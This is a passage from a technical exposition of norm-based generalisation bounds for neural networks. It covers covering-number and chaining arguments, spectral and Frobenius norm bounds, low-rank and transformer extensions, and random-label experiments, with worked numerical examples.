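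ln N ≤ ‖X‖²(s₁⋯s_L)² (Σᵢ tᵢ^(2/3))³ ln(2W²) / ε² = ‖X‖² R_A² ln(2W²) / ε².

The exponent 2/3 comes from this optimisation, and the exponent 3/2 in R_A comes from taking a square root afterwards. In the example, the three layers receive 30%, 65% and 5% of the error. Splitting the error equally would increase the 191 to 315.

Yang (2019) goes through the whole proof in a course paper, *ECE543 Project Paper*, and argues that it leaves little choice of norms. The next step, chaining, requires Euclidean distances, which bring in the spectral norms. The (2,1) norm then removes the extra factor of the width from the covering lemma.

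### From scores to margin losses

If the vector of class scores moves by a distance t, the margin changes by at most 2t, since the correct score and the highest competing score each move by at most t. The margin loss then changes by at most 2t/γ. We can treat the loss as one more activation at the end of the network that depends on the example's label.

From here on we divide distances by √n, so that ε is a root-mean-square difference per example. The margin losses then have a metric entropy of at most

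R²/ε²,  with R = 2B R_A √(ln(2W²)) / γ.

For fixed norms and margin, R does not depend on n. The number of classes enters only through the norms and W, because the proof covers the whole score vector at once. Bartlett and colleagues contrast this with earlier proofs that treated each class separately, which gave bounds with an extra factor of the square root of the number of classes. They leave open whether the same theorem can be proved using Rademacher complexity alone, without covering numbers.

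### Why one scale is not enough

With a single net, the Rademacher complexity of the losses is at most the rounding error plus the bound from Massart's lemma for finite sets:

ε + √(2 ln N / n) = ε + √2 R/(ε√n).

The best ε and the resulting bound, 2(√2 R)^(1/2) n^(−1/4), are both proportional to n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The rate is this slow because Massart's lemma depends on both the number of vectors and their length. A fine net has many members, and the one-scale argument uses the full length for each of them, even though most lie very close to others.

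Chaining uses nets at the scales εⱼ = 2^(−j), for j = 0, 1, …, J. At scale 1 the zero function alone is enough, since all losses lie between 0 and 1. Let vⱼ(f) be the member of the j-th net nearest to f. Then

f = [v₁(f) − v₀(f)] + [v₂(f) − v₁(f)] + … + [v_J(f) − v_{J−1}(f)] + [f − v_J(f)],

where v₀(f) = 0. Each step from one net to the next is short: by the triangle inequality, the j-th has length at most εⱼ + εⱼ₋₁ = 3εⱼ. If Nⱼ is the size of the j-th net, there are at most NⱼNⱼ₋₁ ≤ Nⱼ² different steps at that level. Massart's lemma therefore bounds their largest expected correlation with random signs by

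3εⱼ √(2 ln(Nⱼ²) / n) = 6εⱼ √(ln Nⱼ / n).

The last bracket contributes at most ε_J. Adding everything up gives

Rad ≤ ε_J + (6/√n) Σⱼ εⱼ √(ln Nⱼ).

Since εⱼ is twice the gap between εⱼ and εⱼ₊₁, and covering numbers only grow as the scale shrinks, an integral bounds the sum. This is Dudley's entropy integral:

Rad ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε,  with ε running from α to 1,

for any α between 0 and 1. The factor 4 allows for α falling between two of the scales.

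With entropy R²/ε², every level of the sum contributes the same amount, 6R/√n, because the shorter steps exactly offset the larger number of them. About ½ log₂ n levels bring the leftover error down to 1/√n. The total is therefore of order R ln(n)/√n, and halving it takes only a little more than four times the data. For R = 1 and the best choice of ε or J, the two methods give these bounds on the Rademacher complexity:

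| n | One scale | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.024 | 0.0070 |

Chaining has larger constants, so it improves on a single scale only when the number of examples exceeds a threshold somewhat under 100,000. It would also help little with the cover by rounded weights, because the entropy of that cover grows so slowly as ε shrinks that a single scale is already nearly the best.

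### The bound with its constants

Yang's version of the last step gives a complexity term of 24R ln(n)/√n for a network whose norms stay within limits fixed in advance. For the example network, with inputs of length 1, margin γ = 1 and n = 60,000, R is about 1,200 and the term is about 1,300. The slightly looser constants of Bartlett and colleagues give 3,300. Rounding the weights of a network of almost the same size gave 5.6, or 1.4 by the direct argument. Yang's term falls below 1 only at about 600 billion examples. Without constants and logarithms, it would be R_A/√n = 0.78, which would look almost informative.

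The norm-based bound does better when training barely moves the weights from the reference matrices. If every bᵢ is 0.1 while the spectral norms stay at 1, R_A falls to 0.52 and the term to 3.5. If every bᵢ is 0.01, the term is 0.35. The parameter count is the same in all these cases.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the complexity of the class, but it contains only the product of the spectral norms, not the factor built from the ratios bᵢ/sᵢ.

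### Norms that nobody fixed in advance

The bound so far requires limits on sᵢ and bᵢ to be fixed before training. To remove this restriction, Bartlett and colleagues divide all possible values into boxes. The limits on sᵢ and bᵢ rise in steps of 1/L, and those on 1/γ double each time. Each box gets a share of the failure probability δ. For the k-th step of one norm, the share contains the factor 1/(k(k+1)), and these factors sum to 1 over all k. The union bound then covers all boxes at once. After training, the user applies the bound for the smallest box that contains the network.

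The bound becomes only moderately looser. Each norm in the formula increases by up to 1/L, so if all spectral norms are 1, their product grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than e. Steps of size 1 could multiply it by 2^L. The confidence term gains the logarithms of all the norms, which raises it from 0.020 to 0.055 in the example with δ = 0.01. Yang found a small gap in the original argument, which did not properly cover very large margins, and closed it by letting the boxes for γ extend in both directions.

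### The 2017 experiments with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether the quantities in the bound distinguish easy learning problems from hard ones, rather than evaluating the bound as an error rate. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on standard image datasets with either the original labels or random ones. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 throughout, without weight decay or any normalisation.

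The first plot shows the difference between test and training error alongside the product of the spectral norms during training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The two were closely correlated across the true and random labels, whereas the Euclidean norm of the weights did not show this correlation. But the product kept growing after the difference in errors had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin gave a declining curve instead. The plot rescales the curves so that the two random-label curves meet, so it is evidence of their shape but not their absolute size.

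Other plots show the distribution of margins over the training examples. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. After division by R_A‖X‖/n, a scale based on the theorem, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. MNIST, an easy task of classifying handwritten digits, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 categories, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with its high test error. The normalised margins stabilised during training even though the weights kept growing, and weight decay made no visible difference to them.

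Instead of the (2,1) norm, all these plots use a slightly larger norm from the first version of the paper, the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Bartlett and colleagues report that the choice made a negligible difference. That is reassuring about the plots, but it also means that the experiments do not test the specific form of the second factor in R_A. The experiments also involve essentially one architecture and one training method. The theorem does not explain why gradient descent should find networks with large normalised margins.

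### Controlling the largest error over the sample

Maurey's argument controls an average error over the examples. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, start instead from a theorem by Tong Zhang that controls the largest error on any sample point. For linear predictors with weights of length at most M and inputs of length at most B, it gives

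ln N ≤ (36M²B²/ε²) log₂(8MBn/ε + 6n + 1).

The entropy still grows like 1/ε², and the number of points enters only through the logarithm, so adding points increases the entropy only slightly. This suits convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small filter to many patches of an image. Ledent and colleagues treat each combination of example, patch and output channel as a separate data point, which lets them count each filter once. The 2017 bound uses the layer's full matrix, in which the filter's weights recur for every patch. With 1,024 patches, accounting for the shared weights removes a factor of √1,024 = 32 from that layer's term. Pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, allows a further reduction.

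A cover for the largest error also helps when there are many classes, because the margin depends on the largest change in any single score. The bound now uses the last layer's Frobenius norm instead of its (2,1) norm. With 1,000 classes whose weight vectors all have length a, this reduces the norm from 1,000a to about 32a.

A third change replaces products of the early layers' spectral norms with the measured size of the activations. Ledent and colleagues justify this by using a loss that also counts an example as a failure if its hidden activations exceed a set limit. The spectral norms of later layers remain in the bound unless further measured quantities replace them.

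Long and Sedghi independently solved the problem of shared weights by counting parameters. Their bound contains the product of spectral norms only inside a logarithm, but it does not shrink as the weights approach their initial values. Ledent and colleagues argue that no version of the proof can have both advantages, because either the norms or the number of parameters must appear outside the logarithm.

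### Matrices of low rank

Bounds from 2025 and 2026 allow a separate choice between these two kinds of counting for each matrix. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses the sum of the p-th powers of a matrix's singular values, for p between 0 and 2. At p = 2 the sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the rank, the number of nonzero singular values. For p in between, small singular values add little to the sum even if they are not zero.

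Weight decay gives a reason to expect low rank after training. It penalises the squared entries of the weight matrices. In a network of L layers without activations, the smallest penalty for a given product of the weight matrices is L times the sum of the product's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. In a deep network, this comes close to penalising the rank. Related results hold for some networks with activations.

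The proof splits each matrix into two parts, separating the singular values above a threshold τ from the rest. If the p-th powers of the singular values add up to S, then at most S/τ^p singular values exceed τ. These form a low-rank matrix with few free parameters, so counting parameters bounds the covering number for this part. The remaining singular values form a matrix of small Frobenius norm, and a norm-based argument bounds the covering number for that part. Raising τ lowers the first bound and raises the second, and the best τ balances them.

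If all matrices have rank r, the number of examples needed is of order WrL², up to logarithmic factors, compared with W²L² for a plain parameter count. For W = 1,000 and r = 10, this is a hundredfold reduction. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so the user can choose p for each layer after training. At p = 0, the product of spectral norms appears only in the logarithms.

Ledent, Alves and Lei tested this bound on MNIST, using networks with three nonlinear hidden layers of 300 to 700 units. As the width increased, the bound grew more slowly than competing bounds, while accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed roughly constant. Results were similar for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks were a favourable case, though, because they had four linear layers before each nonlinear one and were trained with the strongest weight decay that still allowed 90% accuracy,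 both of which encourage low rank. The comparison also leaves out constants and logarithms, which in our example made the difference between 0.78 and 1,300. Ledent, Alves and Lei acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless aggressively optimised.

### Trained transformers

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between the tokens of a text, followed by a feedforward step. In the attention step, a query-key matrix determines how much weight each token gives to the others, and a value matrix determines what information passes between them.

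The layer-by-layer argument still works for transformers, but errors can grow quickly. In *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Trauger and Tewari (2023) use a recursion in which each layer multiplies the existing error by c·v·(1 + 4q). Here c, v and q are limits on the spectral norms of the feedforward, value and query-key matrices, and the activation is 1-Lipschitz. If all three limits are 1, the factor is 5 per layer, or about 244 million over 12 layers. Their bound does not depend on the length of the text, which improves on an earlier bound by Edelman and colleagues that contains the logarithm of the length.

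*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) applies the split by singular values to each of these matrices. With rank at most r and bounded spectral norms, its bound is of order √(rLW/n), up to logarithms. The bound from Edelman and colleagues is C^L L^(3/2) √(rW/n), where C is the error growth per layer. The newer bound removes the factor C^L and is smaller by a further factor of L, which is 12 for a 12-layer network. With a limit on the Frobenius norm instead of the rank, C^L shrinks only to C^(L/2), and the dependence on the width worsens from W^(1/2) to W^(3/4). These comparisons use worst-case inequalities to convert one norm into another, so the ranking of the bounds may differ for a particular trained network.

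Sakai and Imaizumi also computed the leading factors of both bounds for BERT Miniatures, a published set of small language models of various depths and widths. The factor in their bound grew more slowly with both depth and width. Optimising p gave p = 0 for every matrix in every model, partly because the attention matrices of each head have rank at most 64 by design. The test therefore supports counting the parameters of low-rank matrices, but gives no evidence that intermediate values of p help in practice.

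They did not compute an error bound for any of these models, and they expect the full bounds would be vacuous. The theorem also covers a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual connections. Even with a constant of 1 and no logarithms, the main term for a 12-layer model of width 768 with full-rank matrices would fall below 1 only with more than 21 million training examples.

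## Networks with bounded Frobenius norms: exponential moments and depth

Covering a small network layer by layer gave a bound of about 1,300. We can instead bound the Rademacher complexity of a network, without covers, in terms of that of a network with one layer fewer, repeating until only a linear predictor remains. In the original form of this argument, each layer doubles the bound, so it grows like 2^L. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced the 2^L to about √L by working with exponential moments, as in the proof for finite sets of predictors. For ten layers, 10,000 examples, and inputs and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound drops from about 10 to 0.047. But both bounds also contain the product of the layers' norms, which can itself grow exponentially with depth.

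The network has L layers, ReLU activations, no biases and a single output. Inputs have length at most B. The j-th weight matrix Aⱼ has Frobenius norm at most mⱼ, and the user fixes mⱼ before training. M is the product m₁m₂⋯m_L. For L = 1 the network is a linear predictor, with complexity at most BM/√n.

### One factor of 2 per layer

Let h(x) be the vector that enters the last activation, so that f(x) = A_L ρ(h(x)). The matrix A_L is a single row of length at most m_L, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

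Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ≤ m_L ‖Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(h(xᵢ))‖.

The last layer's weights have been removed, but the activation remains. The contraction principle removes a 1-Lipschitz function from a signed sum without increasing the bound, but here the sum is inside a norm.

Suppose first that the last hidden layer has one unit. The norm is then |S|, where S is a signed sum, and |S| is the larger of S and −S. Neither sup S nor sup(−S) can be negative when the weights may all be zero, so sup |S| is at most sup S + sup(−S). Flipping all the random signs turns S into −S, so the two suprema have the same expectation, and E sup |S| ≤ 2 E sup S. Contraction now applies to S, without the absolute value. The same bound holds for a layer with many units, because under a limit on the Frobenius norm the supremum is reached with all the layer's weight on a single unit.

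Each of the L − 1 activations therefore costs a factor of 2, and

Rad(F, S) ≤ 2^(L−1) BM/√n.

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) proved this for a family of norms that includes the Frobenius norm. With L = 10, n = 10,000 and all norms equal to 1, the bound is 2⁹/100 = 5.1. Golowich and colleagues quote it with 2^L, which gives 10.2. Both values are useless because these networks have outputs between −1 and 1, so their complexity cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound from 5.1 to 0.1 would take 26 million examples, and each extra layer would quadruple that number.

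For an odd activation such as tanh, with ρ(−t) = −ρ(t), the factor 2 disappears, because changing the sign of a unit's incoming weights changes the sign of its output, so sup S equals sup |S|. Neyshabur and colleagues use this to prove a bound without the factor 2^L for networks in which the sum of the absolute weights into each unit is bounded. Golowich and colleagues note that for activations that are not odd, such as the ReLU, the factor 2 in the contraction step is generally unavoidable.

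### Moving the factors inside a logarithm

Golowich and colleagues keep the factor 2 but put it where it does little harm. Jensen's inequality for the exponential gives, for any λ > 0,

n Rad(F, S) = E sup Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ≤ (1/λ) ln E sup exp( λ Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz step removes the last layer's weights as before, this time inside the exponential. The remaining layers go one by one, by the following lemma. Let g be a convex, increasing function with non-negative values. Then, for any class of vector-valued functions v and all matrices A with Frobenius norm at most m,

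E sup g( ‖Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(A v(xᵢ))‖ ) ≤ 2 E sup g( m ‖Σᵢ σᵢ v(xᵢ)‖ ).

The activation must act on each coordinate separately, be 1-Lipschitz and satisfy ρ(ct) = cρ(t) for every c ≥ 0. This last property, positive homogeneity, holds for the ReLU but not for tanh.

To prove the lemma, write each row of A as its length times a unit vector, wⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖uⱼ. Homogeneity lets us pull the lengths out of the activation:

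‖Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(A v(xᵢ))‖² = Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² ( Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(⟨uⱼ, v(xᵢ)⟩) )².

The squared lengths ‖wⱼ‖² add up to at most m². Assigning all of m² to the row with the largest bracket cannot lower the total, so we need only consider matrices with a single nonzero row w, of length m. The norm is then |S|, where S = Σᵢ σᵢ ρ(⟨w, v(xᵢ)⟩).

Since g is never negative, g(|S|) ≤ g(S) + g(−S), so E sup g(|S|) ≤ 2 E sup g(S) by the symmetry of the signs. A version of Ledoux and Talagrand's contraction principle holds inside any convex increasing function, so we can drop ρ. This leaves g(⟨w, Σᵢ σᵢ v(xᵢ)⟩), and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the inner product by m‖Σᵢ σᵢ v(xᵢ)‖, which completes the proof.

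The factor 2 has the same origin as in the older argument, but it now multiplies the expectation of an exponential. We apply the lemma with g(t) = exp(λm_L t), then with exp(λm_L m_(L−1) t), and so on down to the inputs. Rounding the L − 1 factors up to 2^L, as Golowich and colleagues do, we get

n Rad(F, S) ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L E exp(λZ) ), where Z = M ‖Σᵢ σᵢ xᵢ‖.

No supremum over weights is left. The only random quantities in Z are the signs.

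### Bounding what remains and choosing λ

The logarithm splits the right-hand side into three terms:

(L ln 2)/λ + E Z + (1/λ) ln E exp( λ(Z − E Z) ).

The calculation for linear predictors shows that E Z ≤ MB√n. Flipping one sign σᵢ changes Z by at most 2MB, so Z satisfies the bounded-difference condition in McDiarmid's inequality. The proof of that inequality shows that Z is sub-Gaussian with variance factor M²B²n, so the third term is at most λM²B²n/2.

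As for a finite set of predictors, the best λ makes the two terms that depend on it equal, which gives λ = √(2L ln 2)/(MB√n). Dividing by n gives the theorem:

Rad(F, S) ≤ BM ( √(2L ln 2) + 1 ) / √n.

In the example with ten layers, the mean of Z contributes 100, and the layers and the fluctuations contribute 186 each. Their sum divided by 10,000 is 0.047.

The finite case helps explain the square root. Massart's lemma bounds the largest correlation of 2^L vectors of length r with random signs by r√(2L ln 2), which equals the extra term here when r = MB√n. Each layer adds one choice between S and −S, and L such choices increase the bound about as much as taking a maximum over 2^L vectors. The older proof doubled the whole bound for each choice.

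The logarithm appears because it is the inverse of the exponential. With a general g, the factors 2^L would end up inside g⁻¹, which grows more slowly the faster g grows. But the proof also needs a bound on E g(Z), and Golowich and colleagues point out that this is hard to get when g grows faster than exponentially. For example, the inverse of g(t) = exp(ct²) for t ≥ 0 grows only like the square root of a logarithm. But when all inputs are the same vector of length B, Z is close to the absolute value of a Gaussian variable with variance v = M²B²n, and E exp(cZ²) stays bounded as n grows only if c is below 1/(2v). The depth term √(L ln 2/c) is then larger than √(2vL ln 2), the term we already had.

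### Norms, margins and a comparison with the spectral bound

If every layer has norm 2 instead of 1, M rises from 1 to 1,024 and the bound from 0.047 to 48. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would then require 2.3 billion examples. But the network's outputs can also be 1,024 times as large, and as with linear predictors, the norms matter only relative to the margin γ. The complexity term 2 Rad(F)/γ is below 1 only if γ is above 97 when the norms are 2, or above 0.094 when they are 1.

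Whether a network can have such margins depends on its weight matrices. An orthogonal 100 × 100 matrix, scaled to Frobenius norm 1, shrinks every vector by a factor of 10. Nine such layers shrink a signal by a factor of a billion, which leaves no useful margin. A matrix with Frobenius norm 1 and only one nonzero singular value, however, preserves the length of vectors along one direction.

The example network from the spectral-norm bound, with a single output, has layer sizes 10→100→100→1 and spectral norms of 1. Its Frobenius norms are 3.2, 10 and 1, so M = 31.6. For 60,000 examples and γ = 1, the complexity term is 0.78, compared with about 1,300 for the spectral bound with its constants. This term alone still allows an error rate of 78%, which is worse than random guessing between two classes, even though γ = 1 is the largest margin that these spectral norms allow. Each extra hidden layer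 of the same kind multiplies the Frobenius bound by more than 10, while the spectral bound grows only polynomially with depth. The spectral bound is smaller from seven layers on, but at seven layers both are already close to 10,000.

### Other norms and other architectures

The same proof works when mⱼ limits the sum of absolute weights into each unit of layer j. If the d input coordinates lie between −B and B, Golowich and colleagues obtain

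Rad(F, S) ≤ 2BM √(L + 1 + ln d) / √n.

This proof uses a layer's largest output instead of the Euclidean norm, so it does not need a homogeneous activation and also covers tanh. The bound does not depend on the width. Jiao and colleagues use a version with biases to analyse arbitrarily wide networks.

They also measured this kind of norm product in tanh networks with two hidden layers, trained to solve a differential equation on a square, with no limit on the norms and ten random starts for each width. From width 16 to width 512, the number of parameters grew by a factor of 786 and the median norm product by a factor of 3.8, while the median relative error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%. The example is small and free of noise, but it shows that a norm product can stay moderate while the parameter count grows by a large factor. The theorem requires a norm limit fixed in advance, but a union bound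 removes this requirement, as it does for the spectral-norm bound.

A limit on the Euclidean norm of each unit's incoming weights is too weak to bound generalisation error independently of width, because a layer with W units can still have a Frobenius norm √W times that limit. Neyshabur and colleagues show that networks with three or more layers, if wide enough, can fit any number of points with arbitrarily small per-unit norms, so no generalisation bound that depends only on these norms and the depth can hold.

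*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends the layer-by-layer argument to any ReLU network without loops, including those with max-pooling or with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. It uses the path norm, which is the sum, over all paths from an input to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. Before each step, the proof sorts the neurons by type, because ReLU and pooling units need different treatment. In a favourable case that includes standard residual networks, each layer adds ln 3 under the square root and each pooling layer adds the logarithm of the pooling size. For layered ReLU networks, Neyshabur and colleagues had already shown that the smallest path norm with which a function can be written equals its smallest product of per-unit limits on absolute weights.

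In online learning, each example may depend on earlier rounds. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) replaces the fixed sample with a tree of possible examples and removes layers from the corresponding complexity. For units with incoming weights of length at most 1, the resulting measure of difficulty grows like W^L, up to logarithms and factors that depend on L.

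Exponential constants can also return when a proof uses other information about the weights, such as their rank. According to *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), a bound by Pinto and colleagues for layers of rank r contains √(rW) for each deeper layer, instead of the full matrix dimension that would appear if the analysis ignored rank. But the bound also contains a constant to the power L − 1, as well as the product of spectral norms. Ledent and colleagues report that Pinto and colleagues expect a more careful proof to remove this constant.

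### Removing the depth altogether

Even the √L factor looks unnecessary in some cases. A ReLU network with one unit per layer and positive weights after the first layer computes ρ(⟨w, x⟩) for a single vector w of length at most M, however many layers it has, so its complexity is of order BM/√n. Golowich and colleagues generalise this by showing that, under suitable limits on the norms, some layer of a deep network must behave almost like a single unit.

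Let Γ be a lower bound on the product of the spectral norms. A matrix's Frobenius norm is at least its spectral norm, and the ratio of the two is 1 exactly when the matrix has rank one. The product of these ratios over all L layers is at most M/Γ, so at least one of the first r layers has a ratio of at most (M/Γ)^(1/r). If M/Γ = 10 and r = 100, this ratio is at most 1.023, and the layer's second singular value is at most 22% of its first.

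Now replace that layer's matrix by its leading rank-one part. The output changes by at most

B · (product of the spectral norms) · √( 4 ln(M/Γ) / r ).

The new network passes all its information through a single number. The layers up to that point form a network of depth at most r, and everything after it, however deep, is a Lipschitz function of one variable. On a grid of spacing ε, we can approximate each such function by a path that goes up, goes down or stays level at every step, so the metric entropy of these functions is only of order 1/ε. By chaining, composing a class with all these functions multiplies its complexity by at most a constant times (ln n)^(3/2), apart from a term that does not depend on depth.

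A small r keeps the shallow network simple, and a large r makes the rank-one approximation accurate. The best r is of order √n, up to logarithms. For a 1/γ-Lipschitz loss with the same value at zero output for every example, the result is

Rad(G, S) ≤ c (BM/γ) · min{ (ln n)^(3/4) √K / n^(1/4), √(L/n) },

where K is ln(M/Γ) or 1, whichever is larger, and c is an unspecified constant. The first expression contains neither width nor depth. But halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. For 10,000 examples and K = 1, it is smaller than √(L/n) only for networks with more than about 2,800 layers.

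The method also applies to other bounds, such as the spectral-norm bound, which is at least a constant multiple of BL^(3/2)/√n times the product of the spectral norms. If that product is constant, the bound becomes trivial once L reaches the order of n^(1/3), or about 22 for 10,000 examples. When the Frobenius norms are controlled, Golowich and colleagues can replace the depth factor, but the rate slows to n^(−1/8).

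These theorems require M to stay bounded as the network gets deeper, a condition the paper calls "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, then M = 2^L. In the example with 100 × 100 orthogonal matrices, M/Γ grows by a factor of 10 with every layer, and no layer is close to rank one.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) avoids an explicit dependence on the depth L in its complexity bound by instead restricting the class to networks near their random initialisation, where a proof can control their Lipschitz constants. It leaves open whether polylogarithmic width would be enough. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) bounds the complexity of function classes for deep networks with an explicit depth factor that, up to logarithmic factors, is almost always at most √L or L, depending on the setting.

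### Why a product of norms remains

The product M is not merely an artefact of the proof. Let every input be the same vector of length B, and let each layer pass its signal through a single weight mⱼ. With either sign on the last weight, the class contains functions that output +BM and −BM on the whole sample. Its complexity is therefore at least

(BM/n) E|Σᵢ σᵢ| ≈ 0.8 BM/√n.

For ten layers, the upper bound of Golowich and colleagues is only about six times the lower bound. If each layer's weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most 2 and there are 10,000 examples, the worst-case complexity lies between 8 and 48.

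Their general lower bound also covers spectral norms, where it gains a factor of √W. The construction divides the examples among W orthogonal directions. A diagonal matrix can give each direction its own weight without raising the spectral norm, so the class can fit the signs in each group separately. Limits on the spectral norms alone therefore cannot give a width-independent bound. For more than one layer, however, the construction uses an activation that takes the maximum over all coordinates instead of acting on each one separately.

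Both constructions measure the complexity of raw scores, or of a loss proportional to them. The margin loss is at most 1, so the two constant functions +BM and −BM add only about 1/√n to its complexity. Such a lower bound does not by itself prove that a bound on the classification error must contain M.

Neyshabur and colleagues show, for classification itself, that a network with a norm product of order n, up to logarithms, can give n suitably chosen points any labels with margin 1. The number of examples needed must then grow at least in proportion to the norm product M, again up to logarithms, whereas the upper bounds require a multiple of M². The result also applies to weight decay, which limits only the sum of all squared weights, because in a ReLU network we can shift scale between layers until their Frobenius norms are equal. For ten layers and a total of 40, each norm is then 2 and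 the product is 1,024. If the limit stays at an average of 4 per layer, the required number of examples must grow exponentially with depth.

Lower bounds on complexity also limit what small-norm networks can express. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) combines the upper bound for networks with limited absolute weights with lower bounds from linear functions, which two ReLU units can represent because t = ρ(t) − ρ(−t). Networks that closely approximate a much richer class must be almost as complex as that class, so small norms make generalisation easier to guarantee but leave more approximation error.

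### Networks with few active units

A ReLU network often uses only some of its hidden units on a given input, and different inputs use different ones. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, ask how much this reduces the complexity of a network with one hidden layer. At most k of the W hidden units may be active on any input in a domain fixed in advance. Let a limit the product of the largest outgoing weight and the longest incoming weight vector. Without biases, they prove

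Rad(F, S) ≤ C aB · min{ k, √(Wk/n) (ln 2n)^(3/2) }.

Biases of size at most b, scaled by the outgoing weights, add at most kb/√n. Ignoring sparsity gives 2aBW/√n, so the theorem replaces W by √(Wk), up to logarithms and constants. An earlier bound by Awasthi and colleagues had an extra factor of √d, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Li and colleagues remove this factor, but the version of the conjecture without logarithms is still open.

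The proof counts the number tⱼ of examples that activate each unit j. These counts add up to at most kn. A sum of tⱼ random signs is typically of size √tⱼ, so each unit's correlation with the signs is at most Q√tⱼ, where Q is a common random factor. By Cauchy–Schwarz, Σⱼ √tⱼ ≤ √(Wkn), and dividing by n gives √(Wk/n). A cover and chaining then show that Q is of order aB(ln n)^(3/2) on average. An ordinary cover could turn many exact zeros into small positive outputs. Li and colleagues therefore shift each approximating input to the ReLU slightly downwards, so that inactive units stay inactive.

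The theorem describes how complexity scales, but it offers little numerical improvement at realistic sample sizes. Even with C = 1, the new expression can be smaller than both simpler bounds, kaB and 2aBW/√n, only with more than about four million examples. The proof gives a constant of about 217 for networks without biases, which raises that threshold to about 4 × 10¹⁸.

A lower bound confirms the scaling. Its construction divides the W units into W/k groups of k identical units, with each group responding to only one of W/k orthogonal inputs. Each input activates only k units, but the sign of each group can be chosen independently, so the complexity is of order aB√(Wk/n), which is higher than for a network with only k units.

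The complexity bound no longer depends on width if there are no biases and at most k units are active on each input in a ball. To see this, take an input x and its opposite −x, chosen so that no nonzero unit receives exactly zero. Each nonzero unit is active on exactly one of the two, so there are at most 2k of them, and the complexity is at most 4kaB/√n. If biases may be as large as 0.87aB, the dependence on width returns, because each group of units can be made to respond only within its own small cap of the ball. With or without biases, the limit on active units must hold throughout the chosen domain, so counting active units on the training examples is not enough to apply the theorem.

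## Random labels and measured test error: do complexity measures track practice?

Norm-based bounds can be far above 1 even for small networks. If they were too large by a similar factor for every network, they would still correctly rank how well the networks generalise. Since 2016, researchers have tested complexity measures by training large numbers of networks and measuring their test errors. The results are mostly unfavourable to norms. In a comparison of 2,187 networks, a measure similar to the spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order.

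### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. Since random labels are unrelated to the images, a network can fit them only by memorising. The main tests used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with no weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) or other explicit regularisation. They used the same training settings for true and random labels.

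| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

With true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy. After training on random labels, their test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories. The generalisation gap of the small Inception network rose from 14 to 90 percentage points, although the architecture, sample size and training method were the same. Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories,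 a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without tuning for the task.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorise any n outputs on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at different points x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and gives the j-th hidden unit a threshold just before xⱼ. This unit outputs zero at all earlier points, so we can set the outgoing weights from left to right, each one correcting the output at its own point without changing the earlier ones. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, d is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 weights, while the smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

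### Why the bound over the whole class is vacuous

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits random signs, which is nearly what these experiments tested. Splitting the ten categories into two groups of five, labelled +1 and −1, turns random categories into random signs. The AlexNet that got 99.82% of the categories right got at least as many signs right, so its correlation with the signs was at least 0.996. This is only one draw of the signs, but by McDiarmid's inequality the class's best correlation with 50,000 random signs is almost certainly within 0.02 of its average over draws.

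The complexity of this two-group class is therefore at least about 0.98, so the standard theorem cannot guarantee an error rate below 98% for any network in the class, even though random guessing between two groups gives an error rate of 50%.

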